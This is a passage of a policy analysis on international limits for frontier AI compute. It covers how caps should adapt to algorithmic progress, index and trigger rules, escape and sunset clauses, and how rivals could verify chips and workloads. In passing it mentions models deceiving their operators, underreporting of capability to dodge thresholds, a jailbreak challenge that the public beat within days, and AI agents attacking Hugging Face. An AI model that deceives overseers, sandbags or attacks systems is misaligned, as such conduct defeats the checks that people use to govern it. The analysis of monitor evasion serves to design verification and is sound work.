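A fixed compute cap becomes looser over time, because better algorithms produce more capability from the same amount of computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run must fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year to hold effective compute constant. If they become 16 times as efficient, it must fall to about 6 × 10^23. The parties therefore have to agree on a rule for revising the cap before they know how fast algorithms will improve, what restraint will cost or how dangerous the next models will be.

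### How fast do algorithms improve?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates algorithmic efficiency grows roughly two- to sixfold a year. It also reports that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. Under a constant cap on training compute, effective compute would still triple each year.

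Other estimates vary much more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for models that match earlier ones with less training compute. Its estimates of how much the required compute falls each year range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of around 10, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable because it has so few models to compare.

The table shows the cap needed to hold effective compute at its original level. The last column shows the result if the agreement had instead required a threefold yearly reduction.

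| Actual efficiency gain per year | Cap needed after one year | Cap needed after three years | Effective compute after three years if the cap falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.3 times the original |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | Unchanged |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 8 times |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^22 | 37 times |
| 16 times | 6 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | 152 times |

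A formula that tightens a compute cap at a single yearly rate may go wrong even if the average rate is right. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gain in algorithmic efficiency depends on the size of the training run. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. But for tiny runs of 10^16 FLOP, it could be as little as 20-fold over the decade, or about 1.35 times a year. If progress is also slower for runs just under a cap than for the largest runs, a formula based on the largest runs would tighten the cap too quickly.

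Progress is also uneven over time. According to the same paper, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer accounted for 72 percent of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, 72 percent of a thousandfold gain is a factor of about 145. A cap that fell by the same factor every year would be too strict in most years and far too loose after a change like that.

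### News about cost and news about danger

The parties will also learn more about what restraint costs and how much danger it removes. Suppose again that company A gives up 500,000 of its one million chips. At that point, the marginal cost and the marginal benefit are both $10 billion a year. For each further 100,000 chips the company gives up, the marginal cost rises by $2 billion and the marginal benefit falls by $1 billion.

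In the first case, customers start paying more for stronger models, which are no more dangerous than expected. The marginal cost of restraint rises by $3 billion. Cost and benefit are now equal when A gives up 400,000 chips, so the cap should rise from 500,000 to 600,000.

In the second case, outside tests show that new models deceive their operators more often than expected. The marginal benefit of restraint rises by $3 billion, so A should give up 600,000 chips and the cap should fall to 400,000. If a single discovery raises both the cost and the benefit by $3 billion, the cap should stay where it is.

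A safety floor moves differently. Suppose that at a floor of 100,000 chips, the last chips in safety research are worth as much there as they would be in serving customers, which is $8 billion a year per 100,000. For each further 100,000 chips, the value of safety research falls by $4 billion:

- If customers would now pay $10 billion for the use of 100,000 chips, the floor should fall to 50,000. But the higher cap also brings stronger models sooner, which makes safety research more valuable, so the parties might reasonably leave the floor alone.
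- If the new danger doubles the value of all safety research, the floor should rise to 200,000.

The second change makes sense only if more research can reduce the danger. If safety research isn't working, extra chips for it may achieve little, and the parties have to rely more on the cap.

### Four ways to revise a limit

| Method | Who can manipulate it? | How fast does it act? | What might companies do in advance? |
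|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Nobody, unless the parties renegotiate | On the agreed date, whatever has happened | Rush to finish large runs before the cap falls |
| Index formula | Anyone who can influence the index | As soon as new data appear | Try to move the index |
| Trigger based on capability or incidents | Developers whose models take the tests, and anyone who can cause or hide an incident | Within weeks of a result, if the rule is automatic | Hold scores just below the threshold |
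| Review body with power to decide | Governments and companies that put pressure on its members | After months, or never if its members disagree | Buy chips in the hope of a higher cap, then lobby for one |

**Index formulas.** The United States once limited the lead in petrol to a number of grams per gallon, so the permitted total rose and fell with petrol sales. Newell and Pizer (2008), in *Indexed Regulation*, extend Weitzman's comparison to rules of this kind. An index can loosen a limit when restraint is unexpectedly expensive and tighten it when restraint is cheap. But it adds noise if it has little to do with the cost, and overcorrects if it swings too widely. When the variations are small, a limit proportional to an index is better than a fixed one if:

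variation of the index < 2 × correlation × variation of the ideal limit

Suppose the parties tie a compute cap to customers' spending on AI. The ideal cap has a standard deviation of 10 percent of its average, and spending has a correlation of 0.8 with the shock to the cost of restraint. The indexed cap is then better than a fixed one if the standard deviation of spending is less than 16 percent of its average, and it works best at 8 percent. At 25 percent, which is plausible in such a young industry, the indexed cap is worse than a fixed one.

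The parties could correct for this by indexing only part of the cap. If spending varies by 25 percent, the cap should change by about a third of a percent for every 1 percent change in spending. If the parties know the correlation, this partial index is never worse than a fixed cap, and it achieves 64 percent (0.8 squared) of the gain from perfect information about costs. Newell and Pizer find few, if any, such rules in practice.

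They also warn that an index, like a fee, is less attractive if it tends to rise with the harm, as spending on AI might.

Another drawback of tying a company's cap to its own output is that the company can raise its cap by producing more. *Output and Attribute-Based Carbon Regulation Under Uncertainty* (Kellogg, 2019) shows that such standards can still do better on average than flat ones when demand is uncertain. The result assumes that each extra unit of pollution does about the same harm, which is more realistic for a tonne of carbon dioxide than for a training run.

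The parties could instead index the cap to algorithmic efficiency, so that it halves whenever efficiency doubles. But companies keep their newest methods secret, and this rule would give them another reason to. If a company found a method that doubled efficiency, publishing it would help rivals and halve the company's own cap, while keeping it secret would let the company double its effective compute under the old cap.

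The AI Futures Project proposes that the regulator adjust the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research according to a capability index. Suppose the parties want the index to rise by no more than 8 points a year, but it rises by 12 while companies use 5 percent of their compute for capability research. If the speed of research is proportional to the square root of its compute, as Gan assumes, capability research's share would have to fall to about 2.2 percent to meet the target.

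If the index rises by one point a month, a company that hides four points of its model's ability delays the tighter limit by four months. The checks for deliberate underperformance described earlier may catch a large deception more easily than a shortfall of a few points, which could also come from ordinary variation between tests. If the highest score in the industry sets everyone's limit, competitors also gain from one company's deception and have little reason to report it.

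The AI Futures Project also suggests that the United States tighten its risk ceiling if China adopts similar rules and loosen it if China accelerates. This rewards Chinese restraint, but a false report of Chinese acceleration could lead the United States to loosen its ceiling.

An agreement could use the number of AI incidents as a trigger for changing its limits. Incidents are easier to count than capabilities, but the count is hard to interpret. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious actors. A higher count the next year might mean that models had become more dangerous, or only that more people were using them. Finke also points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits in place could cause incidents on purpose. Companies that wanted the limits relaxed could hide theirs.

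A review body can weigh evidence that no formula accounts for. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement assigns a technical body to update thresholds to keep pace with AI. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues want changes to require the approval of only a few parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996.

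They could act this fast because the treaty separates adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the amounts or dates for chemicals that the treaty already controls. The parties first seek consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, as long as it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change normally binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

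An AI agreement could use the same division. The parties could lower a FLOP threshold by adjustment, but would need an amendment to extend the agreement from training to inference. The Montreal timetable, which requires expert panels to report at least every four years, would be too slow. If effective compute under an unchanged cap tripled each year, it would grow 81-fold in four years.

Majority voting also doesn't work with only two parties, because each can block any change. Deadlock then favours whichever side wants more capability, since an unchanged FLOP cap allows more capable systems over time. The parties could reverse this by having the cap fall every year by default, for example by a factor of three, unless both agreed on a different number.

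### Preparing for the next revision

Companies respond to an expected revision before it happens. Suppose a permit costs $500 million today and companies expect next year's smaller supply to raise the price to $800 million. If they can save permits, they will keep some for next year, which raises today's price. Pizer and Prest (2020), in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating*, find that when firms can trade permits across time, the choice between a price and a quantity depends on what firms expect the government to do, rather than on the slopes in Weitzman's formula.

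Accurate expectations about how the limit will change can help if the authority revises it for good reasons, because companies then start adjusting early. But even if rivals ban saved permits, companies could still accumulate other advantages. The AI Futures Project warns that during a pause in training they might generate data for later use, and that human researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

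The parties could also stockpile chips. If A has one million chips and may use 500,000 for capability research, ending the cap lets it double that research immediately. If it has meanwhile expanded to four million chips, it can increase the research eightfold. The AI Futures Project calls this unused capacity "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff when an agreement collapses. The danger is greater under an international agreement than under domestic rules, since the agreement could last for years or decades. To limit this danger, the parties would have to cap the total stock of chips as well as their use.

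### What does an adaptive speed limit guarantee?

A regulator usually knows less than the company it regulates, and doesn't know how much risk the company is willing to take. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the rule that works best in the worst case. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and can't scale it back. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm. The company learns which by scaling up, waiting, or both. It learns at least as much as the regulator, but it gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure.

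Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if the choice were its own, given what it knows, and makes that the maximum for the period. The company can stay below the maximum without paying anything but may not exceed it. In the next period, the regulator updates the maximum using any new evidence.

For example, suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the technology is beneficial:

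| Scale | Yearly value to society if beneficial | Yearly value if harmful | Average at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | −$8 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | −$30 billion | $0 |

The limit for the first year is 1. By the second year, new evidence has changed the chance that the technology is beneficial, either raising it to 80 percent or lowering it to 30 percent. At 80 percent, scale 2 is worth $10 billion on average and the limit rises to 2. At 30 percent, the limit stays at 1 because the company can't reverse what it has already done. The regulator expects this plan to be worth about $7.8 billion over the two years.

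Suppose the company receives twice society's benefit and bears half the harm. If it considered only the current year, it would stay below the limit only if it put the chance of a beneficial technology below one in six. Society would want it to stop if the chance were below four in nine. So if the company holds back, it must have learned something that gives society an even stronger reason for caution.

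Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, whatever the company learns and however strongly it favours risk, society does at least as well on average under this rule as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. No rule can guarantee more. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has a reason to replace partway through, provided there are finitely many possible scales. Companies can therefore trust that the rule will stay in place even if the regulator can't bind its successors. The result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time, for instance through safety research.

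Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), adds that the boundary should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A company's complaint that the limit is expensive would not be enough without evidence.

The guarantee does not protect against the regulator's mistakes. If the true chance that a technology is beneficial is 30 percent, not 60, the first limit is already too high. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a catastrophe can still happen. The model has one company and perfect enforcement. Two rival states may draw different conclusions from the same test, so there would be no single belief on which to base the limit. A company in a race may go to the limit even when it has learned something alarming. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

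In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they also wrote that the 2023 call for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm and scaling had taught people a lot.

### Temporary relief at a price

Even a well-designed limit may temporarily become too burdensome for one party. An escape clause lets that party suspend its obligation for a time, usually with a penalty, without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that governments can't foresee all the domestic pressure they will face, so they may sign a deeper agreement if it includes such a clause. The penalty must be high enough to stop them using the clause routinely, but low enough that they prefer it to cheating or leaving.

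In the earlier comparison of caps and fees, using another 100,000 chips for a year saves company A $11 billion if restraint turns out to be expensive and $7 billion if cheap. A will always buy relief if it costs $5 billion and never if it costs $15 billion. If the harm from the added risk is valued at $10.5 billion, relief should cost the same amount, because A will then buy it only when the savings exceed the harm.

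If A and B are states, A could pay B directly or pay into a joint fund for safety research. A could return the revenue from a domestic tax straight to its own companies, but it couldn't do that with a payment to a rival. An escape clause gives relief to the party that invokes it, whereas a permit reserve gives relief to everyone who can buy from it.

Temporary relief from compute limits is harder to reverse than temporary relief from trade rules. A country that raises a tariff for a year can lower it again, but a company that uses extra chips for a year keeps the models and algorithms it developed, which could give it a permanent lead. Extra compute is therefore safer to offer for serving customers than for capability research. If one side does get relief for research, the other would probably demand the same extra amount.

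### When should the limits end?

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap training compute, and asks when they should raise the cap. The agreements in the survey include treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specifies the conditions under which it has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit clauses mostly deal with states that want to leave early.

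Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing AI limits on several criteria, including how accurately they reflect the danger, how easy they are to verify and how much freedom they leave to states:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limits last until all parties agree to end them | Medium | High | Low | They may continue after the danger has passed |
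| A fixed period | Low | High | Medium | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Others may dispute the reason, as with North Korea's exit from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | A quiet period under the limits says little about stronger models |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | A state whose membership is required can block the change by staying out |
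| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |

Finke gives accuracy the most weight, which favours the last condition. But it is hard to write a safety test that will remain convincing. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If passing the first trial had been the agreement's condition, the parties would have relaxed the limit because of a defence that soon failed.

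Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of conditions:

- The limits apply for five years. During that time, a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
- The parties have to approve the conditions. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
- A state can withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice.

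The notice period is based on how long it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is building a data centre to use them in. The fastest a leading data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond. But the same notice gives little protection against a member that leaves with a large stock of idle chips, because that member would not need to build anything. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

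Five years is also a long time to keep a compute cap unchanged. If effective compute under the cap tripled each year, it would grow 243-fold over that period, and if it rose tenfold each year, it would grow 100,000-fold. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the cap. To stop dangerous capabilities from appearing before the organisation finishes its work, the parties would have to tighten the cap during those five years as well as decide when to loosen it.

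If an extension at the end of the period requires everyone's consent, a state that expects to win a renewed race can refuse. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement is enough, but that group would have to include both the United States and China to work.

### Easy to revise, easy to erode

States are more willing to sign a limit they can change, because they risk less if it turns out to be a mistake. But every review is a chance for companies and governments to weaken it. If each yearly review has a 20 percent chance of loosening the cap for reasons unrelated to evidence, the chance of at least one such change in five years is 67 percent. A party that expects its rival to win a higher cap will start preparing for one, so fear of a change can do damage even if the cap stays the same.

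Making a cap easier to lower than to raise would reduce the risk. Outside evaluators could be allowed to lower it temporarily as soon as a test revealed a new danger, while raising it would require both sides' consent and a waiting period. This makes sense when only the mistake of setting the cap too high is irreversible. But a state may refuse to sign if it fears that evaluators will keep lowering the cap and its rival will veto every increase. A guaranteed minimum, such as the 400,000 chips in the opening example, would limit that fear, but the parties could not go below it without a new agreement, even if AI proved much more dangerous than they expected.

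A scheduled yearly reduction is a reasonable default for a FLOP cap, even though nobody knows the right rate. If the schedule assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and they improve only twofold, effective compute falls to 30 percent of its original level in three years. The side that wants more compute then has to present evidence that the cap is too strict. Under a constant cap it doesn't need to, because its effective compute grows every year that the talks fail.

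## How could each side check the other's compute?

A party can check a rival's compute in five steps. It gets a list of the rival's chips, compares the list with production and sales records, visits the listed sites, searches for sites missing from the list, and finds out what the listed chips are being used for. The first four steps show how much compute the rival has, which is enough to verify a cap on installed chips. Verifying a limit on training runs or on shares of compute also requires the fifth step.

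| Step | Who observes what | What it can establish | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | A joint body receives each party's list of chips and sites | What each party claims to have | Yes |
| Reconciliation | Auditors compare the list with records from chipmakers, sellers and buyers | Roughly how many chips are missing from the list | Partly, and better for new chips than for old ones |
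| Inspection | Inspectors check chips and serial numbers at listed sites | That the listed chips are there, or switched off | Yes, if the host lets inspectors in |
| Search | Intelligence agencies study satellite images, electricity use and tips from informants | That a large undeclared site is unlikely | For large sites only |
| Workload checks | Sensors and auditors examine electrical signals, network traffic and job records | What kind of work the chips did | Only in experiments and designs |

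### Declaring and counting chips

In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, each party has 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections. Parties update it every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days in advance. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. States have exchanged such lists before. The signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty gave each other inventories of their largest warships, and the 1991 START I treaty included a classified exchange of strategic weapons' locations.

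A declaration is only a claim, but it gives the other side something to disprove. Auditors can start with simple subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips acquired − chips resold − chips destroyed − chips declared

Suppose records show that B acquired 1.08 million chips and resold 20,000, inspectors have certified the destruction of 30,000, and B declares that it has one million. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. Inspectors can use this gap to work out how large a hidden site could be, but it doesn't prove that B is cheating, because some chips may have been stolen or miscounted.

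Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the specialized memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a registered site. Scher and colleagues propose halting production at any factory where inspectors couldn't do this. They note that China has its own emerging supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

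Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even a 1 percent error in the worldwide count would be about 200,000 chips, enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP by the estimate quoted earlier.

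Each side also controls some of the records. American officials can demand Nvidia's sales data, but Chinese officials would have to trust the copies they received. American officials would likewise have to trust the copies of Chinese chipmakers' data that China gave them. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors spot-check the data. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules honestly at home.

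### Inspecting the declared sites

Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre from inside, and they can check the declared chips by sampling them. Suppose B declares one million chips but has moved 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, to a secret site. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Without serial numbers, B could show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

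The inspectors must choose the sample themselves and arrive before B can bring the chips back. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Seals and cameras can cover the time between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, already operates more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place.

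Inspectors can also confirm that chips are switched off, so if they can't tell what a cluster is doing, they can require its operator to shut it down and then check that it stays off. The owner would lose the use of the chips, but the rival wouldn't have to guess what they were doing. This fallback is the main reason Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could keep declared chips under control even if the limits became much stricter, but it doesn't work for chips that inspectors haven't found.

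### Searching for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, stopping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden capacity. They argue that finding hidden capacity will become unmanageable first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Inspectors can track a known chip however strict the limit is, but a small data centre looks much like any other building.

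Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data centre from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that would be unusual on an ordinary building of the same size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Smaller sites are also harder to pick out in electricity records. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, as do millions of ordinary businesses.

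Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single public analysis of satellite images. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

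The table shows what such sites could do, using the same assumptions as before (16-bit arithmetic at one-third utilisation):

| Hidden H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Number of GPT-4-sized runs | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^24 | 0.05 | About a year |
| 1,000 | 10^25 | 0.5 | 35 days |
| 10,000 | 10^26 | 5 | 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 10^27 | 50 | 8 hours |

The yearly totals would be about three times as large with 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic.

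Searching for sites therefore can't enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. The parties would have to find every cluster of about 100 chips, but they can expect to find only those with about 10,000 or more. A site with slightly fewer than 10,000 chips could break the limit every four days. Search is more useful for a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would take almost ten years to reach. But 100,000 well-concealed chips could still reach it in about a year.

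The margin matters less when the cap on installed chips is high. If A is allowed 500,000 chips, hiding 10,000 more would add 2 percent to its compute, and hiding 100,000 more would add 20 percent. But if B is allowed only 100,000, as under the 8-to-1 ratio discussed earlier, hiding 100,000 more would double its compute.

Several small sites could also work together. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will be able to train one model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, ten hidden sites with 1,000 chips each would be nearly as useful as one with 10,000, and much harder to find.

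Below the detection limit, the parties have to rely mostly on chip records and people. A secret project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Scher and colleagues think whistleblower programmes would help most with international checks, because they can reveal what foreign inspectors can't otherwise see. Harack and colleagues say states can set up interviews and similar checks on personnel fairly quickly, but warn that these are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

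If inspectors can track every new chip, the parties would only need to find the chips that were already hidden when the agreement began. Those chips would normally become less useful as they aged, but they would still be dangerous if better algorithms increased their usefulness faster than they wore out.

### Confirming what declared chips are doing

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about the computations inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They discuss on-chip mechanisms, which are part of the AI chip, and off-chip mechanisms, which are separate devices such as sensors on the power supply or equipment attached to network cables. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes the same distinction and treats checks on personnel as a further layer.

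An electricity meter is the simplest off-chip device, but it is a poor way to count operations because some take much more energy than others. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a dishonest operator could do without making the meter reading suspicious. They based the calculation on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips and expressed the result as a fraction of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work:

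| What the verifier has or assumes | Most hidden work it can't rule out |
|---|---|
| A trusted meter, and confirmation that the declared work ran in the declared number format | 1.16 |
| It also re-runs the declared work to measure how much energy it needs | 0.34 |
| It also assumes that hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads in the tests | 0.071 |
| It also knows more precisely how much power the machine uses apart from computing | 0.059 |

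The first figure is above 1 because hidden work could use a faster number format, so a meter alone rules out very little. The figures are worst cases, but in tests that imitated cheating, hidden work equal to as much as 41 percent of capacity passed unnoticed. At a site with 100,000 chips, the bound in the second row would allow hidden work worth 34,000 chips, and the bound in the last row would allow 5,900. But the lower figures require the verifier to know the chips' clock speed, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no deployable method can confirm it yet. Without the clock speed, the bound is about 1 even if the verifier re-runs the work.

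Electrical signals may be better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A detection program learned the current patterns of the chip when it was idle or running a model for users (inference), then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When the program monitored the chip continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

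An alarm shows only that the work differs from what the operator declared. An undeclared weather simulation could set it off as easily as secret training, so inspectors would have to investigate. The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making them, the program may learn to accept training and never raise an alarm. Kimpson therefore wants the verifier to witness the recordings and later test the program with known examples of forbidden work.

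The experiment used one chip and one small model, and the disguises didn't adapt to the program. False alarms could also make the method impractical in a large data centre, even if it works well on one chip. At one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, monitoring 100,000 chips separately would produce more than 11,000 an hour, though the test was too short to predict the true rate.

An auditor can also repeat part of a training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes schemes in which a developer saves snapshots of a model during training and records the training data. Auditors choose segments of the run, repeat them, and check that each segment leads from one snapshot to the next. This tests whether the declared run happened as described. To find out whether the chips also did something else, the auditors need a complete record of the chips' activity.

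*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting part of that record from network traffic. A device on every connection between the data centre and the outside world would compute a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes. Later, it could pick some at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the hashes and the declared work.

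The number of random checks a verifier needs depends on the share of false records it wants to be able to detect, not on the volume of traffic. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If 1 percent are false, 320 checks give the same chance.

The device doesn't require both sides to trust the same processor. A passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that only hashes are leaving. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but nobody has built one yet. The design also assumes that inspectors have ruled out any other connection to the outside. It is meant only to keep the results of secret work from leaving the data centre, so a party could still train a forbidden model inside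 and keep it there until withdrawing from the agreement.

On-chip mechanisms could measure the work more directly. One proposal, FlexHEG, puts a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case. It would keep the verifiable count of operations in each training run that a FLOP limit needs, and it would erase its secret keys if somebody opened the case. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure on-chip monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and data centres would then have to replace or modify their existing chips.

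Trust is the harder problem, because nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. China would therefore have little way of knowing that an American monitoring chip wasn't also being used to spy. For this reason, Harack and colleagues see off-chip devices as the quicker option. These don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in older factories or test each other's. They might be ready after several months of focused work, although the cost and difficulty of using them on a large scale are unknown.

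Harack and colleagues would combine such equipment with a neutral data centre that the parties build, guard and inspect together. The operator's data centre would produce hashes of its data, code and models. The operator would submit the encrypted originals to the neutral centre, where agreed programs would test whether the work followed the rules. The rival would learn the result without seeing the data. Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which let two parties run a calculation on private data and see only the answer. These features could produce the hashes without new network equipment, if they can withstand attacks by a state.

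### What it takes to check shares

To check the split in the opening example (at most 500,000 of A's million chips for capability research and at least 100,000 for safety research), auditors need a label for every chip-hour and some evidence that the label is right. Sensors might confirm that chips labelled idle were idle and that chips labelled as serving customers were running inference, but they can't distinguish safety research from capability research.

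The parties could check some of this by counting chips. With 2025 methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than inference does. If A used only slow connections between the 400,000 chips that serve customers, it would be hard to train a large model on them. Inspectors could count the chips in each building and check the cables. A could still use the same chips to run existing models that do AI research, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to detect than training a new model.

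Each side still needs to check the other's total number of chips, even if it can verify how the declared chips are divided. Suppose A divides its declared chips correctly but hides another 100,000 and uses them all for capability research. Its true safety share falls only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, but it is using 600,000 chips for capability research, 20 percent more than the cap allows.

### What openness gives away

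Checks that reassure a rival may also help it. In a war, a register of data centres would be a list of targets, and an inspector who reads job records might learn how to build a better model. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. Each state wants to see enough to be sure the other is complying, but a state that shows that much may leave itself exposed. By this argument, rivals can agree only where a check reveals compliance and little else.

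Counting chips in large commercial data centres comes close to meeting that condition. Satellites can find most of these sites, so declaring them reveals little beyond the exact number of chips. Declaring small or military sites reveals much more, because their locations may be secret. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires states to gather their chips in a limited number of places, partly so that others can disable them if a state breaks the agreement. This makes a breakout riskier, but it also makes an honest state easier to attack.

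Technical measures mainly protect what is inside the data centre. Hashes hide the data, splitters let the operator see what the verifier receives, and a neutral data centre can report a result without revealing a model. Harack and colleagues argue that a perfect system of this kind would remove the conflict between transparency and security. In practice, the neutral data centre would be a valuable target because it would handle both sides' most sensitive models and methods. Harack and colleagues say that how to keep it safe from every party still needs research.

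Institutional arrangements can protect some sensitive information that technology can't. States can keep AI chips away from other military equipment, so that inspectors see less of it. They can use automated checks for routine cases and call in human inspectors only when the results are unclear. Sensitive sites could have more sensors and fewer foreign visitors, though Scher and colleagues warn that this might look unfair. Harack and colleagues suggest studying data centres built in containers, which inspectors could verify and monitor before a military moved them to a secret location.

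Sharing records after a delay also helps protect secrets, since a training method is less useful to a rival six months after its discovery. But in the earlier example, six months of hidden work was enough to give B a permanent lead. Parties that use delayed records therefore also need a faster check, such as a sensor alarm, to catch a breakout in time.

These replies are strongest for a cap on the total number of chips in commercial data centres, because inspectors mostly need to count hardware. They are weaker for limits on training runs and shares, which depend on tools that developers have not yet built or tested at scale. They are weakest for military and intelligence sites. A state that refuses to open those sites is asking its rival to accept some unchecked compute, and an exempt military data centre with 100,000 chips could do as much as a hidden one of the same size.

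## How much monitoring is enough, and for how long?

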